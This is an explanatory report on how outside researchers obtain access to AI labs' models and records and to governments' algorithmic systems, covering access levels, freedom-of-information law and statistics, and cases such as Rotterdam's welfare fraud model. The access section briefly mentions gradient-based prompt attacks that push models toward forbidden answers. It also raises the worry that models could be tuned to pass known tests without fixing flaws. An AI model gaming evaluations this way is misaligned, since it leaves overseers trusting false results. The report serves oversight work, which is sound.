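# Outside researchers' access to AI labs and to governments' AI systems

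## What do outsiders need to see, and how can they ask for it?

Outside access to artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who neither work for an organisation nor answer to it can examine the AI systems it builds or uses, and its records about them. Most people who seek it are academics, journalists, non-profit investigators or specialist testers. They look at two kinds of organisation. Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Government AI users are public bodies that use AI systems, built in-house or bought, in their work or their decisions about people. For example, a welfare office might use software to pick out which claimants to investigate for fraud.

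AI labs and governments know far more about their systems than the people those systems affect. In 2013 the US state of Michigan launched MiDAS, a fraud-detection system that automatically issued tens of thousands of denials. Its error rate was 93%, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Of the independent AI researchers surveyed for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. The respondents belong to a coalition that campaigns for access, so the figure may well be higher than it would be across the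 whole field.

### What there is to inspect

Outsiders inspecting a lab need to see more than its model, the trained network that produces the answers, because the model is only part of what determines risk. Brundage and colleagues list about three dozen other sources of information, from computing records to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. For public bodies, Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) advises investigators to seek documentation, code and data, and to read the procurement papers.

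| Where | Material | What it contains | A question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The model | Answers to test inputs and, with deeper access, internal signals and weights | Can it help with a cyberattack once it no longer refuses? |
| Lab | Safety tests | Results, test questions, scoring rules, logs of model outputs | Did the company soften or omit a bad result? |
| Lab | Internal documents | Board minutes, approval emails, decision logs | Who approved the release, and what did they know? |
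| Lab | Usage logs | Records of events and operations in live systems | How often do safeguards fail with real users? |
| Lab | Incident records | Internal incident reports, user complaints, reports of vulnerabilities | Did the company already know of this failure? |
| Public body | Contracts | Tenders, requests for proposals, signed agreements | Who built the system, and what did they promise? |
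| Public body | Impact assessments | Privacy, equality and human rights assessments | Which risks did the agency see before it started? |
| Public body | System settings | Input variables, code, the file that calculates scores | Does age or gender raise a person's score? |
| Public body | Error rates | Performance evaluations | How many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong? |
| Public body | Decisions about people | Scores and outcomes, broken down by group | Does one group face investigation more often than others? |

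Some of these materials are much harder to get than others. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent more than a hundred records requests to public bodies in eight European countries for an investigation of welfare fraud algorithms. Its reporters graded how hard each kind of record was to obtain in the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). Caseworker handbooks and privacy impact assessments were easy, performance evaluations and lists of input variables were of medium difficulty, source code and the model file were hard, and training data was very hard. So investigators tend to get an agency's description of its system well before they get the records they need to check it.

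When a private firm built the system, agencies often refuse requests about how it works, saying the information is proprietary. Amnesty International suggests asking instead for data on outcomes, which can reveal discrimination without access to the code. Plain questions also help, such as one in Amnesty's *Template Request for Information* (2025) about how easily an official can depart from the decision the system proposed.

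### How deep access to a model can go

Researchers describe access to a model with terms from software testing, and most use the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete. The evaluator sees the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the signals inside the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output). The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

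Each step up in access allows tests that the previous one rules out. A black-box evaluator can run a set of test questions or write trick prompts by hand, but there are so many possible inputs that this amounts to educated guessing. With gradients, an algorithm can work out which change to a prompt pushes the model fastest towards a forbidden answer. With fine-tuning, an evaluator can find out whether a model that refuses to help with something dangerous is still capable of helping. Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

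*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about how the particular system behaves in practice. That minimum can still be too little, since how much access is enough depends on the question. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), inputs and outputs may be enough to show that an application discriminates unlawfully, but estimating the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model may take much more.

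Access also has dimensions other than depth. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to surrounding material, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate from access to the model. Time can be very short, as when Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

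Papers also draw the borders between the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues say a black-box evaluator may sometimes read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. Brundage and colleagues count that access as grey-box. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone exactly what access an evaluator had, so it is better for a test report to list what the evaluator could do.

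### Six routes

Outsiders have six main ways to get any of this material, and they differ most in who can refuse access.

| Route | Who holds the right | Who decides | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary programme | Nobody; the lab invites | The lab | The researcher, on terms agreed with the lab |
| Freedom-of-information request | In principle anyone | The public body, then an appeal body or court | The requester |
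| Researcher access mandate | Researchers who meet the law's conditions | The company or a regulator, depending on the law | The researcher, within privacy and confidentiality limits |
| Government evaluator | A state agency, by law or by agreement | The agency, or the lab where no law compels it | The agency |
| Commissioned audit | The auditor, under a contract | The client who pays | Whoever the contract names, often the client |
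| Independent collection | Nobody; researchers use what any customer can use | The researcher, until the company objects | The researcher, at some legal risk |

A freedom-of-information (FOI) law lets anyone request records from public bodies, which can withhold some of them on legal grounds called exemptions. The law doesn't cover private companies, so people can use it to request a lab's documents only if a public body holds copies. Data protection law provides a narrower tool, the subject access request, which lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them. Lighthouse Reports asked welfare recipients in Rotterdam to file such requests for their own risk scores.

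A researcher access mandate directly obliges companies to give qualified researchers access to data or systems for stated purposes. The main example is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the largest online platforms and search engines and has one route for public data and another for internal data.

Researchers have no such right under the voluntary programmes, so they have nowhere to appeal if a lab gives less access than it promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI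 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the pilot fell short of the promise, but he credited the company for doing something nobody had forced it to do.

A law can give government evaluators more power to demand access. One proposal to the NTIA followed the model of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

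The problem with commissioned audits is their lack of independence. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) sorts evaluations into first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (no contract with the provider). By that standard, many organisations that the industry calls third-party evaluators are second-party, because they work under an agreement with the lab. However, "third-party evaluator" now usually means any organisation outside the lab that tests its models.

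Independent collection needs no permission. Researchers open test accounts that imitate ordinary users, or query a model through its API, the interface that programs use to access a service. They risk a closed account or a lawsuit, for instance over a breach of the terms of service. An open letter published with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asked AI companies for a safe harbour, or legal and technical protection for good-faith research. The fear of legal action has some basis, since the Coalition for Independent Technology Research reports that big AI labs have sent aggressive subpoenas to small non-profits.

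### Six stages at which access can fail

Whatever the route, a project has to get through six stages before the public learns anything from it. A failure at any stage is obstruction if no legitimate reason explains it.

1. Eligibility: who may ask.
2. Scope: which material the right or the offer covers.
3. Decision: who decides, and how fast.
4. Delivery: what actually arrives, and whether anyone can analyse it.
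5. Completeness: how much of the promised material is there.
6. Publication: what the researcher may tell the public.

Rotterdam's fraud algorithm shows several of these in one case. Dutch law let the reporters ask, so eligibility was not an obstacle. The city released source code and technical documentation but not the model file, which was needed to calculate risk scores (completeness). Getting that file took a year of appeals and side negotiations (decision). At one point the city agreed to create synthetic training data in place of the real records, which would have let the reporters build a similar model but not the same one (delivery). At the appeal hearing, the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the machine learning model as a PDF. The city handed over the file soon afterwards, and the reporters then published all their materials. By The Markup's count, the public got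 a full picture of the algorithm six years after its introduction in 2017. Rotterdam had already stopped using it in 2021.

Much of the current argument at the labs is about the last stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators, yet they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement with METR leaves publication to METR but lets Anthropic require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

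Losses at the six stages compound, which makes access look better than it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers plan 100 projects.

| Stage | Share that gets through (invented) | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 80% | 80 |
| Scope | 75% | 60 |
| Decision, in time to be of use | 70% | 42 |
| Delivery | 80% | 34 |
| Completeness | 70% | 24 |
| Publication | 85% | 20 |

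Multiplying the shares of projects that pass each stage (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85) gives just under 0.20, so about 20 projects in 100 end in usable, published research, even though no stage stops more than three in ten of those that reach it. This calculation does not assume that the stages are independent, because each share applies only to projects that passed the stage before. An official who reported only the approval rate would report 70%. Removing every loss at the decision stage would raise the total from 20 to about 29.

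Incomplete material can still be useful. Lighthouse Reports, for example, had less technical access in Spain and wrote about the caseworkers who used the algorithms there. Access can also be harder to get than statistics show, because researchers who expect a refusal may never apply and so aren't counted.

### When a refusal is legitimate

Refusing access is sometimes right. Testing whether a lending system discriminates may require personal data that loan applicants have an interest in keeping private. Access can also create security risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. People who review several labs can also leak trade secrets without acting in bad faith, because they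 carry what they have learned from one lab to the next. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential.

A refusal is legitimate when the holder can identify the particular item and the harm its release would do, and when no milder measure would prevent that harm. Milder measures include redaction, delay, and use of a secure research environment, where researchers analyse confidential data on a controlled computer system and only checked results leave. Citing privacy, security or trade secrets is not enough on its own. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, applies similar reasoning to publication. Its signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property,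 customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Many of them work for evaluators and so have a stake in these rules, but their list of permitted reasons concedes quite a lot to the companies.

Blanket refusals fail this test. Mia Leslie, writing for the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, reports that many people who requested information about automated decisions from UK authorities found that the authorities applied exemptions in a blanket manner, especially the one for prejudice to law enforcement. Rotterdam made a similar argument, saying that fraudsters would game the system if they could see the model file. The reporters replied that the most influential variable was age, which claimants cannot change. Rotterdam's argument might have been sound for another algorithm, but it did not fit this one, and it took someone outside the city administration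 to point this out.

The hardest cases are those in which an evaluator can't judge a model's risk without information that the lab regards as crucial intellectual property. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap occurs and leads to arguments and redactions. One precaution under discussion is for lab employees to watch the evaluators as they work. This might stop leaks, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators need privacy too, and that without it outsiders can hardly trust their independence or their results.

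## How well do freedom-of-information laws work?

Governments with FOI laws usually count the requests they get and publish the outcomes, so there is a long record to judge these laws by. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) dates from 1966, and Britain's Act took effect in 2005. According to Worthy and Hazell's *Disruptive or beneficial?*, an official commission concluded in 2016 that the British Act was "generally working well". The figures since then are more mixed, and in the United States they are getting worse.

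### From the request to the court

In Britain, anyone can request information from any of more than 48,000 public authorities, according to Alex Parsons of the civic charity mySociety in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The authority has 20 working days to reply, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest.

Many requests end at the first stage, the search for the information. A central government body can refuse a request if finding and retrieving the information would take more than 24 hours of work. For other bodies, the limit is 18 hours. At the official rate of £25 an hour, those limits come to £600 and £450. The time officials spend considering whether to release something doesn't count towards the limit. Warren Seddon, who runs FOI regulation at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told the committee that he would worry if it ever did,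 because a regulator can hardly check an estimate of that time the way it can check an estimate of search time.

If the search finds the record, the authority may withhold only what falls under an exemption. Some exemptions are absolute. For the others, officials have to apply a public-interest test and release the record unless the case for withholding it is stronger. Usually the staff who know the subject make this judgement, and the authority's FOI team checks the draft reply.

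A requester who is refused can ask the authority for an internal review, then complain to the ICO, then go to a tribunal that looks at the whole case afresh. The ICO and the tribunal charge nothing. Further appeals can go as far as the Supreme Court, but only on points of law.

US federal agencies also have 20 working days to respond, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. They sort requests into simple and complex ones, search for the records, and black out whatever falls under one of nine exemptions. The Act has no general public-interest test, although since 2016 an agency has had to foresee some harm from disclosure before it withholds most kinds of record. A dissatisfied requester appeals to the agency itself. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, offers mediation but can't order a release. The requester has to sue to get a binding decision,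 whereas a British requester can get one from the regulator for free.

### What requesters receive

British central government bodies received about 94,000 requests in 2025, Eirian Walsh Atkins, the Cabinet Office's deputy director for FOI, told the Procedure Committee, citing official statistics. That total covers only the ministries and other bodies that the Cabinet Office monitors. Nobody adds up the requests sent to councils, police forces and hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, although most people who complain to the ICO sent their requests to these bodies.

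US agencies received 1,501,432 requests in fiscal year 2024 and a record 1,707,197 in fiscal 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The table shows the outcomes alongside British figures for January to March 2026 from the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). The two columns are only roughly comparable because the British percentages are shares of requests received and the American ones are shares of requests closed.

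| Outcome | UK central bodies, January to March 2026 (20,592 received) | US agencies, fiscal 2025 (1,635,055 closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Released everything | 26.1% | 9.5% |
| Withheld some or all under an exemption | 25.5% | 40.9% |
| Held no such records | 19.1% | 29.7% |
| Refused over cost or fees | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Anything else, such as unclear, repeated or (UK) unfinished requests | 18.6% | 19.4% |

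Both governments also publish higher figures that leave out some requests. The Cabinet Office puts full releases at 37%, excluding requests that were unclear or sought information the body didn't hold. The Department of Justice reports that 94% of requests led to a full or partial release, but it counts only those that reached a decision about exemptions, which is half of those closed. Of all the requests agencies closed, 47% led to a release, and most of those releases were partial.

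British bodies used the cost limit to refuse 2,196 requests in that quarter, or 29% of all requests for which they withheld some or all of the information. An investigator can sometimes avoid the limit by asking for less, but this takes another exchange of letters, and it fails when the body stores its records in a way that makes any search slow.

The American totals are a poor guide to how an agency would treat a request for material such as an algorithm's documentation. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, many from people who wanted immigration files. This helps explain why two privacy exemptions make up 61% of all exemptions cited. The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information makes up less than 1%, although it is an obvious ground for refusing requests about systems built by private firms.

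### Prompt replies and withheld records

In the first quarter of 2026, British central bodies answered 89% of requests on time, up from 76% a year earlier. This figure measures only how punctual the replies were, not how much information was released. Refusals and replies that no records exist count as on time if they meet the deadline, as does a reply after several months if the law permitted the extension. An authority can therefore improve its figure by refusing quickly, while a careful search for awkward records can lower it.

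Punctuality at the main government departments fell from 91% to 88%. The overall rate rose because the other monitored bodies improved from 61% to 91%. One of them, the National Archives, had been struggling with a large number of requests for old military service records. Among requests that bodies could decide, the shares released in full and refused in full both rose that quarter, while the share partly withheld or still waiting fell from 44% to 31%.

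In the United States, agencies closed about 136,000 more requests in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but they released everything in only 9.5% of cases, down from the 12.1% that Massoglia reported for fiscal 2024 in *People are requesting more government records than ever* (2026). Massoglia, who edits the records-request site MuckRock, attributes much of the growth in closed requests to administrative closures, which shorten the queue without releasing any records. Some agencies ask people who have waited a long time whether they are still interested, and close the case within days if they don't reply. In August 2025 the Energy Department announced that everyone who had filed before October 2024 had to email it to keep their requests open, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

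Even so, the backlog of overdue requests grew to 339,671 by the end of fiscal 2025, 27% more than a year earlier and over three times as many as in 2015. Simple requests took 49 days on average, up from 23 in 2015, and a quarter of complex ones took more than 100 days. Meanwhile, the staff shrank by 16% across 25 large agencies and by 54% in the Department of Education, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A Washington Post count cited by the news outlet NOTUS found at least 26 lawsuits in which agencies told the court that staff cuts had weakened their ability to respond.

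### Contesting a refusal

People who challenge a refusal often win. In 2025, 28% of internal reviews in British central government overturned the first decision at least in part, according to Rosenbaum's *Asking for more* (2026). The ICO sides wholly or partly with the complainant in about 55% of cases. In Scotland, which has its own law and regulator, the share was 77% in 2025–26, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). These percentages don't show how often refusals in general are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In Scotland, only 1% of requests reach the Commissioner.

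Martin Rosenbaum, a former BBC journalist who trains people to use the Act, blames incentives for many of the bad refusals. An FOI officer who releases something sensitive may get into trouble, while one who wrongly withholds information gets little blame when a reviewer reverses the decision months later, so officers withhold when in doubt. Rosenbaum is not a neutral observer, since the Cabinet Office once spent £15,000 on legal fees in a failed attempt to keep records from him. But his explanation fits the reversal rate.

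Overturning a refusal takes a long time. Jenna Corderoy, an investigative reporter, told the Procedure Committee that an internal review takes 20 to 40 working days and that a case reaches the tribunal about a year after the request. Her estimate now looks optimistic, because complaints to the ICO rose from 7,639 to 10,713 in a year, and by May 2026 the office needed eight months to assign a new case. Including the original 20 working days and the review, a requester waits ten or eleven months before the ICO starts work on the complaint. Seddon expected the wait for assignment to reach about 16 months by the end of the financial year, on a slightly reduced budget. Corderoy said the delay takes the sting out of a journalist's story. An agency may also have stopped using an AI system by the time a researcher gets information about it, as Rotterdam had.

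An organisation can also avoid disclosure by keeping embarrassing matters out of its records. In July 2026 whistleblowers alleged that engineers at Britain's grid operator, Neso, had instructions to write documents in forms that FOI wouldn't cover. Neso hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found failings in culture, governance and control. The data journalist Claire Miller, in *Freedom of Information in the news* (2026), summed up the findings as "less cover-up, more records management issues". Cover-ups and poor record-keeping affect a requester in much the same way, because an appeal body can't order the release of a document that nobody wrote or kept.

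The ICO sometimes acts against a whole organisation rather than ruling on individual requests. In the week to 4 December 2026, Miller noted enforcement action against a council that had let its backlog build up and a reprimand for a public body that had decided on its own to "suspend" someone's FOI rights.

### Experiments with real requests

Official figures can't show whether a freedom-of-information (FOI) law makes a difference, since an agency might have answered an informal request anyway. Worthy, John and Vannoni tested this in *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, a field experiment on about 4,300 English parish councils, the lowest tier of local government. They asked each council for its organisational chart, sending some a formal FOI request and others an informal one that didn't mention the law. They also asked the councils to put the information online, which goes beyond what the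 Freedom of Information Act requires.

*Better than asking* (Worthy and colleagues, 2016) found that formal requests were twice as likely as informal ones to get a response. They also led more councils to publish the information. This is good evidence that a legal right adds something to goodwill, even in tiny councils that may have only a part-time clerk. It is weaker evidence about contested records, because the councils were asked for an organisational chart, which is easy to find and embarrasses nobody.

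Officials may also treat requesters differently depending on who they are. Lagunes and Pocasangre, in *Dynamic Transparency* (2017), tested this in Mexico. They submitted 307 requests to government bodies in 2007, 2013 and 2015, in the name of a man with a common name and no apparent connections. In 2007 they also sent the same requests to 87 comparable bodies from a man who appeared to have influence. The bodies mostly did not favour him. This comparison covered only one kind of status, in one year, so it can't rule out bias against, for example, a reporter known for critical stories.

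Over the eight years, Mexican public bodies answered requests more often and provided more information, but they also took longer. *Freedom of Information in Mexico* (2018), a summary of the audit in Chicago Policy Review, adds that officials increasingly used fees as a barrier. British bodies became more punctual, while Mexican answers became fuller but slower, which is a reason to measure speed and content separately.

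### A right without an entrance exam

Despite the delays, FOI laws let researchers request records without being vetted, which they can rarely do elsewhere. Anyone can make a request without a university affiliation, a data-protection plan or an officially approved research question. British law requires officials to ignore who is asking, and the ICO estimates that more than ten million people in Britain have made a request at some time. The American Act is also open to anyone, though its fees depend partly on whether the requester is a company, a scholar or a journalist. Those fees covered only 0.4% of what FOIA cost the government in fiscal 2025.

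Requesters don't have to give a purpose, which suits investigators who don't yet know what they will find. Once the records arrive, the agency can't control what the requester writes about them. MySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes requests and replies as they happen, so other people can find the answers with a search engine. Parsons argued to the committee that this lets more people benefit from work the authority has already paid for.

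The most important feature of a freedom-of-information law is the right to appeal to an outside body. It means the official who wants to keep a record secret doesn't have the final say, whereas a lab running a voluntary access programme does. But the right is much less useful when the appeal body takes a year to start on a case.

### Requests written with AI

Chatbots have made requests easier to write, and often longer. Ben Worthy of Birkbeck College surveyed FOI officers in local government, who thought that AI had helped to write about 5% of requests in January 2025 and 11% a year later. These figures are guesses, and they don't separate requests that people tidied up with AI from those that a chatbot wrote in full. In an ICO poll, about 12% of people said they made a request because an AI tool had suggested it while they were researching something.

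AI's effect on the number of requests is harder to determine. Requests to British government departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545, and Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause. But in the first quarter of 2026, departments received only 239 more requests (about 2%) than in the same quarter of 2025. The increase is clearer at the appeal stage. Complaints to the ICO rose by 60% in each of the last two quarters of 2025–26, and appeals in Scotland rose by 83% over the year. Seddon suspects that chatbots give people the confidence to contest refusals they would once have accepted, but acknowledges having no hard evidence.

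The ICO published *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) in May. The guidance doesn't change the law. In the guidance itself, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the ICO tells authorities that a request written by AI can still be valid, even if it cites court cases that don't exist. If the wording is unclear, officials should ask what the person wants. If the request is too broad for the cost limit, they should help the person narrow it. They may refuse when someone uses AI to send near-identical requests repeatedly or to disrupt their work. This seems sensible, since it targets the requester's conduct rather than the tool, but FOI officers must still decide whether a long, unclear request is harassment or just a first attempt.

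The most important part of the guidance for outside scrutiny is that both the information staff generate with AI at work and the prompts they typed are open to FOI requests. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority has to search them.

Most proposals for coping with the load would either let authorities refuse more requests or have them publish more information in advance. British officials have discussed lowering the cost limit above which authorities can refuse a request, according to press reports. Eddie Copeland, who heads London local government's innovation team, wants councils to publish as much as possible so that residents find answers without asking. Miller points out that chatbots suggest FOI requests because they can't find the information online. The government is nevertheless consulting on whether to abolish the code that makes English councils publish their spending,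 senior salaries and property holdings. It argues, among other things, that people could still use FOI.

### Private companies and South Africa's exception

Most FOI laws cover only public bodies, although Britain's separate rules on environmental information also cover some other organisations, such as utility companies.

South Africa went further by extending the right of access to private bodies. Its constitution gives everyone a right to information held by another person if they need it to exercise or protect a right, and the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 puts this into practice. A request to a public body needs no reason, but a request to a private body must identify the right at stake and explain why the record is required to exercise or protect it. The company then has 30 days to reply and can rely on a separate list of exemptions for private bodies, including trade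 secrets and commercial confidentiality.

The courts have read "required" fairly strictly. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Appeal turned down a shareholder who wanted a family company's accounting records to value his shares. But in 2014 the same court ordered the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to give its environmental master plan to the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a community group worried about pollution around a steelworks. The group relied on the constitutional right to an environment that isn't harmful to health. The judges rejected the company's objection that the group was trying to take over the job of the state's regulators.

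So the law can force a company to release an important internal document, although in this case it took roughly three years and two rounds in court. Until 2021, if a private body refused a request, the requester had little choice but to sue, which most people can't afford. Requesters can now complain first to the Information Regulator, an independent public body.

The need to name a right would also make some AI requests easier to justify than others. A rejected loan applicant who suspects a discriminatory model has an obvious right to point to. A researcher who wants a lab's test results to judge whether a new model could help with a cyberattack would find it harder to say whose right the documents would protect.

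## What have information requests shown about governments' use of AI?

Researchers were using FOI laws to test how open governments are about their algorithms years before officials had chatbots. In the best-known early attempt, *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 US states about six predictive programs, including tools that forecast where crime will happen and tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Almost none of the public bodies supplied enough information to show what policy choices the programs contained or whether they were useful and fair. The exception was Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which used a model to screen reports of child neglect and provided the model's factors, the weight of each one, and a substantial account of how its developers had built it.

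Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but that a bigger obstacle was how little information the agencies themselves had. Often the agency had never written down what it wanted the program to achieve or whether it had checked the results, and the developer had told it little. The same year Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, analysed US agencies' replies to requests for algorithms and found their policies and practices inconsistent.

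Since then, governments have come to record much more about the AI they use, partly because registers and impact assessments require it. But in 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to keep a vendor's documents secret.

### What Rotterdam's files revealed

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what the reporters received from Rotterdam about its fraud model and what they did with it. Their first request brought the source code, a list of variables ranked by importance, evaluations of the model's performance and the city's handbook for data scientists. They received the model file after a year of appeals. Collecting everything took nearly two years, and none of the dozens of other cities they contacted gave them as much.

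Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The code behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had released them by mistake. According to the reporters' account for the Pulitzer Center, they could have run their experiment without the records, but having them made the results more robust.

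The model took 315 pieces of information about each welfare recipient and passed them through 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. The combined answers gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year.

The reporters tested whether gender itself changed the score by making two copies of the training data, one with everyone's gender set to male and the other with everyone's set to female, and running both through the model. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any difference between a person's two scores came from gender. They also compared the scores of real men and real women, which reflect other differences between the groups, such as age. They repeated these tests for all 315 variables.

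Being young, being female, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch each raised a person's score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent public body, considers it indirect ethnic discrimination to select people as high-risk because of their language. The files also contained a script for checking whether the model singled out particular groups. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used this script, but said similar internal checks had led it to suspend the model.

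### A minister's conversations with ChatGPT

Requests can also show how officials use general-purpose AI. In January 2025 a New Scientist journalist read an interview in which Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he often had conversations with ChatGPT. The journalist asked Kyle's department for those conversations.

The wording of the request mattered. The first version, DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025), asked on 14 January for an export of the whole account, and the department refused it on 11 February. The same day, the department received a narrower request, DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025), for the prompts Kyle had written in his capacity as secretary of state and the responses to them. It released those on 11 March.

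The conversations were fairly harmless. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what words such as "antimatter" mean. The release mattered more as a precedent for disclosing such conversations. New Scientist called it a world first, and the ICO later took the same position on disclosure in its guidance on AI.

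Few people have managed to repeat the journalist's success. Researchers in Canada, Australia and elsewhere asked the journalist for advice on similar requests, but many of their attempts failed as governments relied more on exemptions. In Britain, a later request established that Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, had not used ChatGPT in her official role. When the journalist asked for the department's internal messages about the original story, the department refused the request as vexatious and said that sorting the messages would take too long.

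### Asking 44 public bodies the same questions

Researchers can also use FOI requests to survey public bodies. For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) asked 44 British bodies in October 2024 how they black out sensitive passages in documents and whether they use AI to do it. An AI tool that blacks out too much would withhold information that the public has a right to see.

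| Sector | Asked | Answered | Answered "not held" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trusts and other health bodies | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Central government | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Leading universities | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| Total | 44 | 30 | 15 |

Only one of the 30 bodies that answered was using AI. It was introducing Smartbox.ai, which suggests redactions for staff to check. Only six bodies reported any redaction training.

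These results are less certain than they look. Chen left out the other 14 bodies, which either never replied or refused on grounds of cost. If all of them used AI, the total would be 15 of 44, about a third, instead of one. Central government bodies answered least, and they may be the ones an outsider most wants to know about. FOI also covers only recorded information, so an organisation asked about its biggest challenges can properly answer "not held" if nobody has written them down. That answer doesn't mean that the organisation has no challenges, or that its staff never use AI informally.

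Even so, the "not held" replies show that half the bodies that answered had no written procedure for deciding which words to remove from a public document.

### Why requests fail

Information requests still often fail because records are missing. Thousands of British civil servants were using Redbox, a chatbot built inside government, when New Scientist asked for their prompts. Departments replied that they did not keep them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), its data protection specialist Jon Baines found this surprising. He noted, however, that courts have ruled that public bodies don't have to keep public records before archiving.

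The Scottish Government gave a similar reply about its ministers in *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*. It reported no logged visits to ChatGPT from ministers' official devices, but it keeps those logs for only six months. If an official turns off an AI tool's chat history, perhaps without considering FOI requests, an FOI search will find nothing there.

In other cases the record exists but the vendor has it, beyond the direct reach of FOI laws, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out. Both British and American law can cover records that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf, so access depends heavily on the contract. Lawyers for people whom Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused of fraud learned most of what they know about the system through lawsuits. One told The Markup in 2023 that he still wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm.

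Agencies that do hold a vendor's documents may call them trade secrets. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, requested records about Fraudcaster, a program that US states and cities use to detect benefit fraud. Many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Some released contracts, which required the vendor to deliver tests of the program's validity. But when EPIC asked for the test results, agencies stalled or said the results were proprietary or confidential.

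The leading American ruling on this exemption is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about food stamps. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the programme. At the time, courts generally let agencies withhold a company's information only if releasing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

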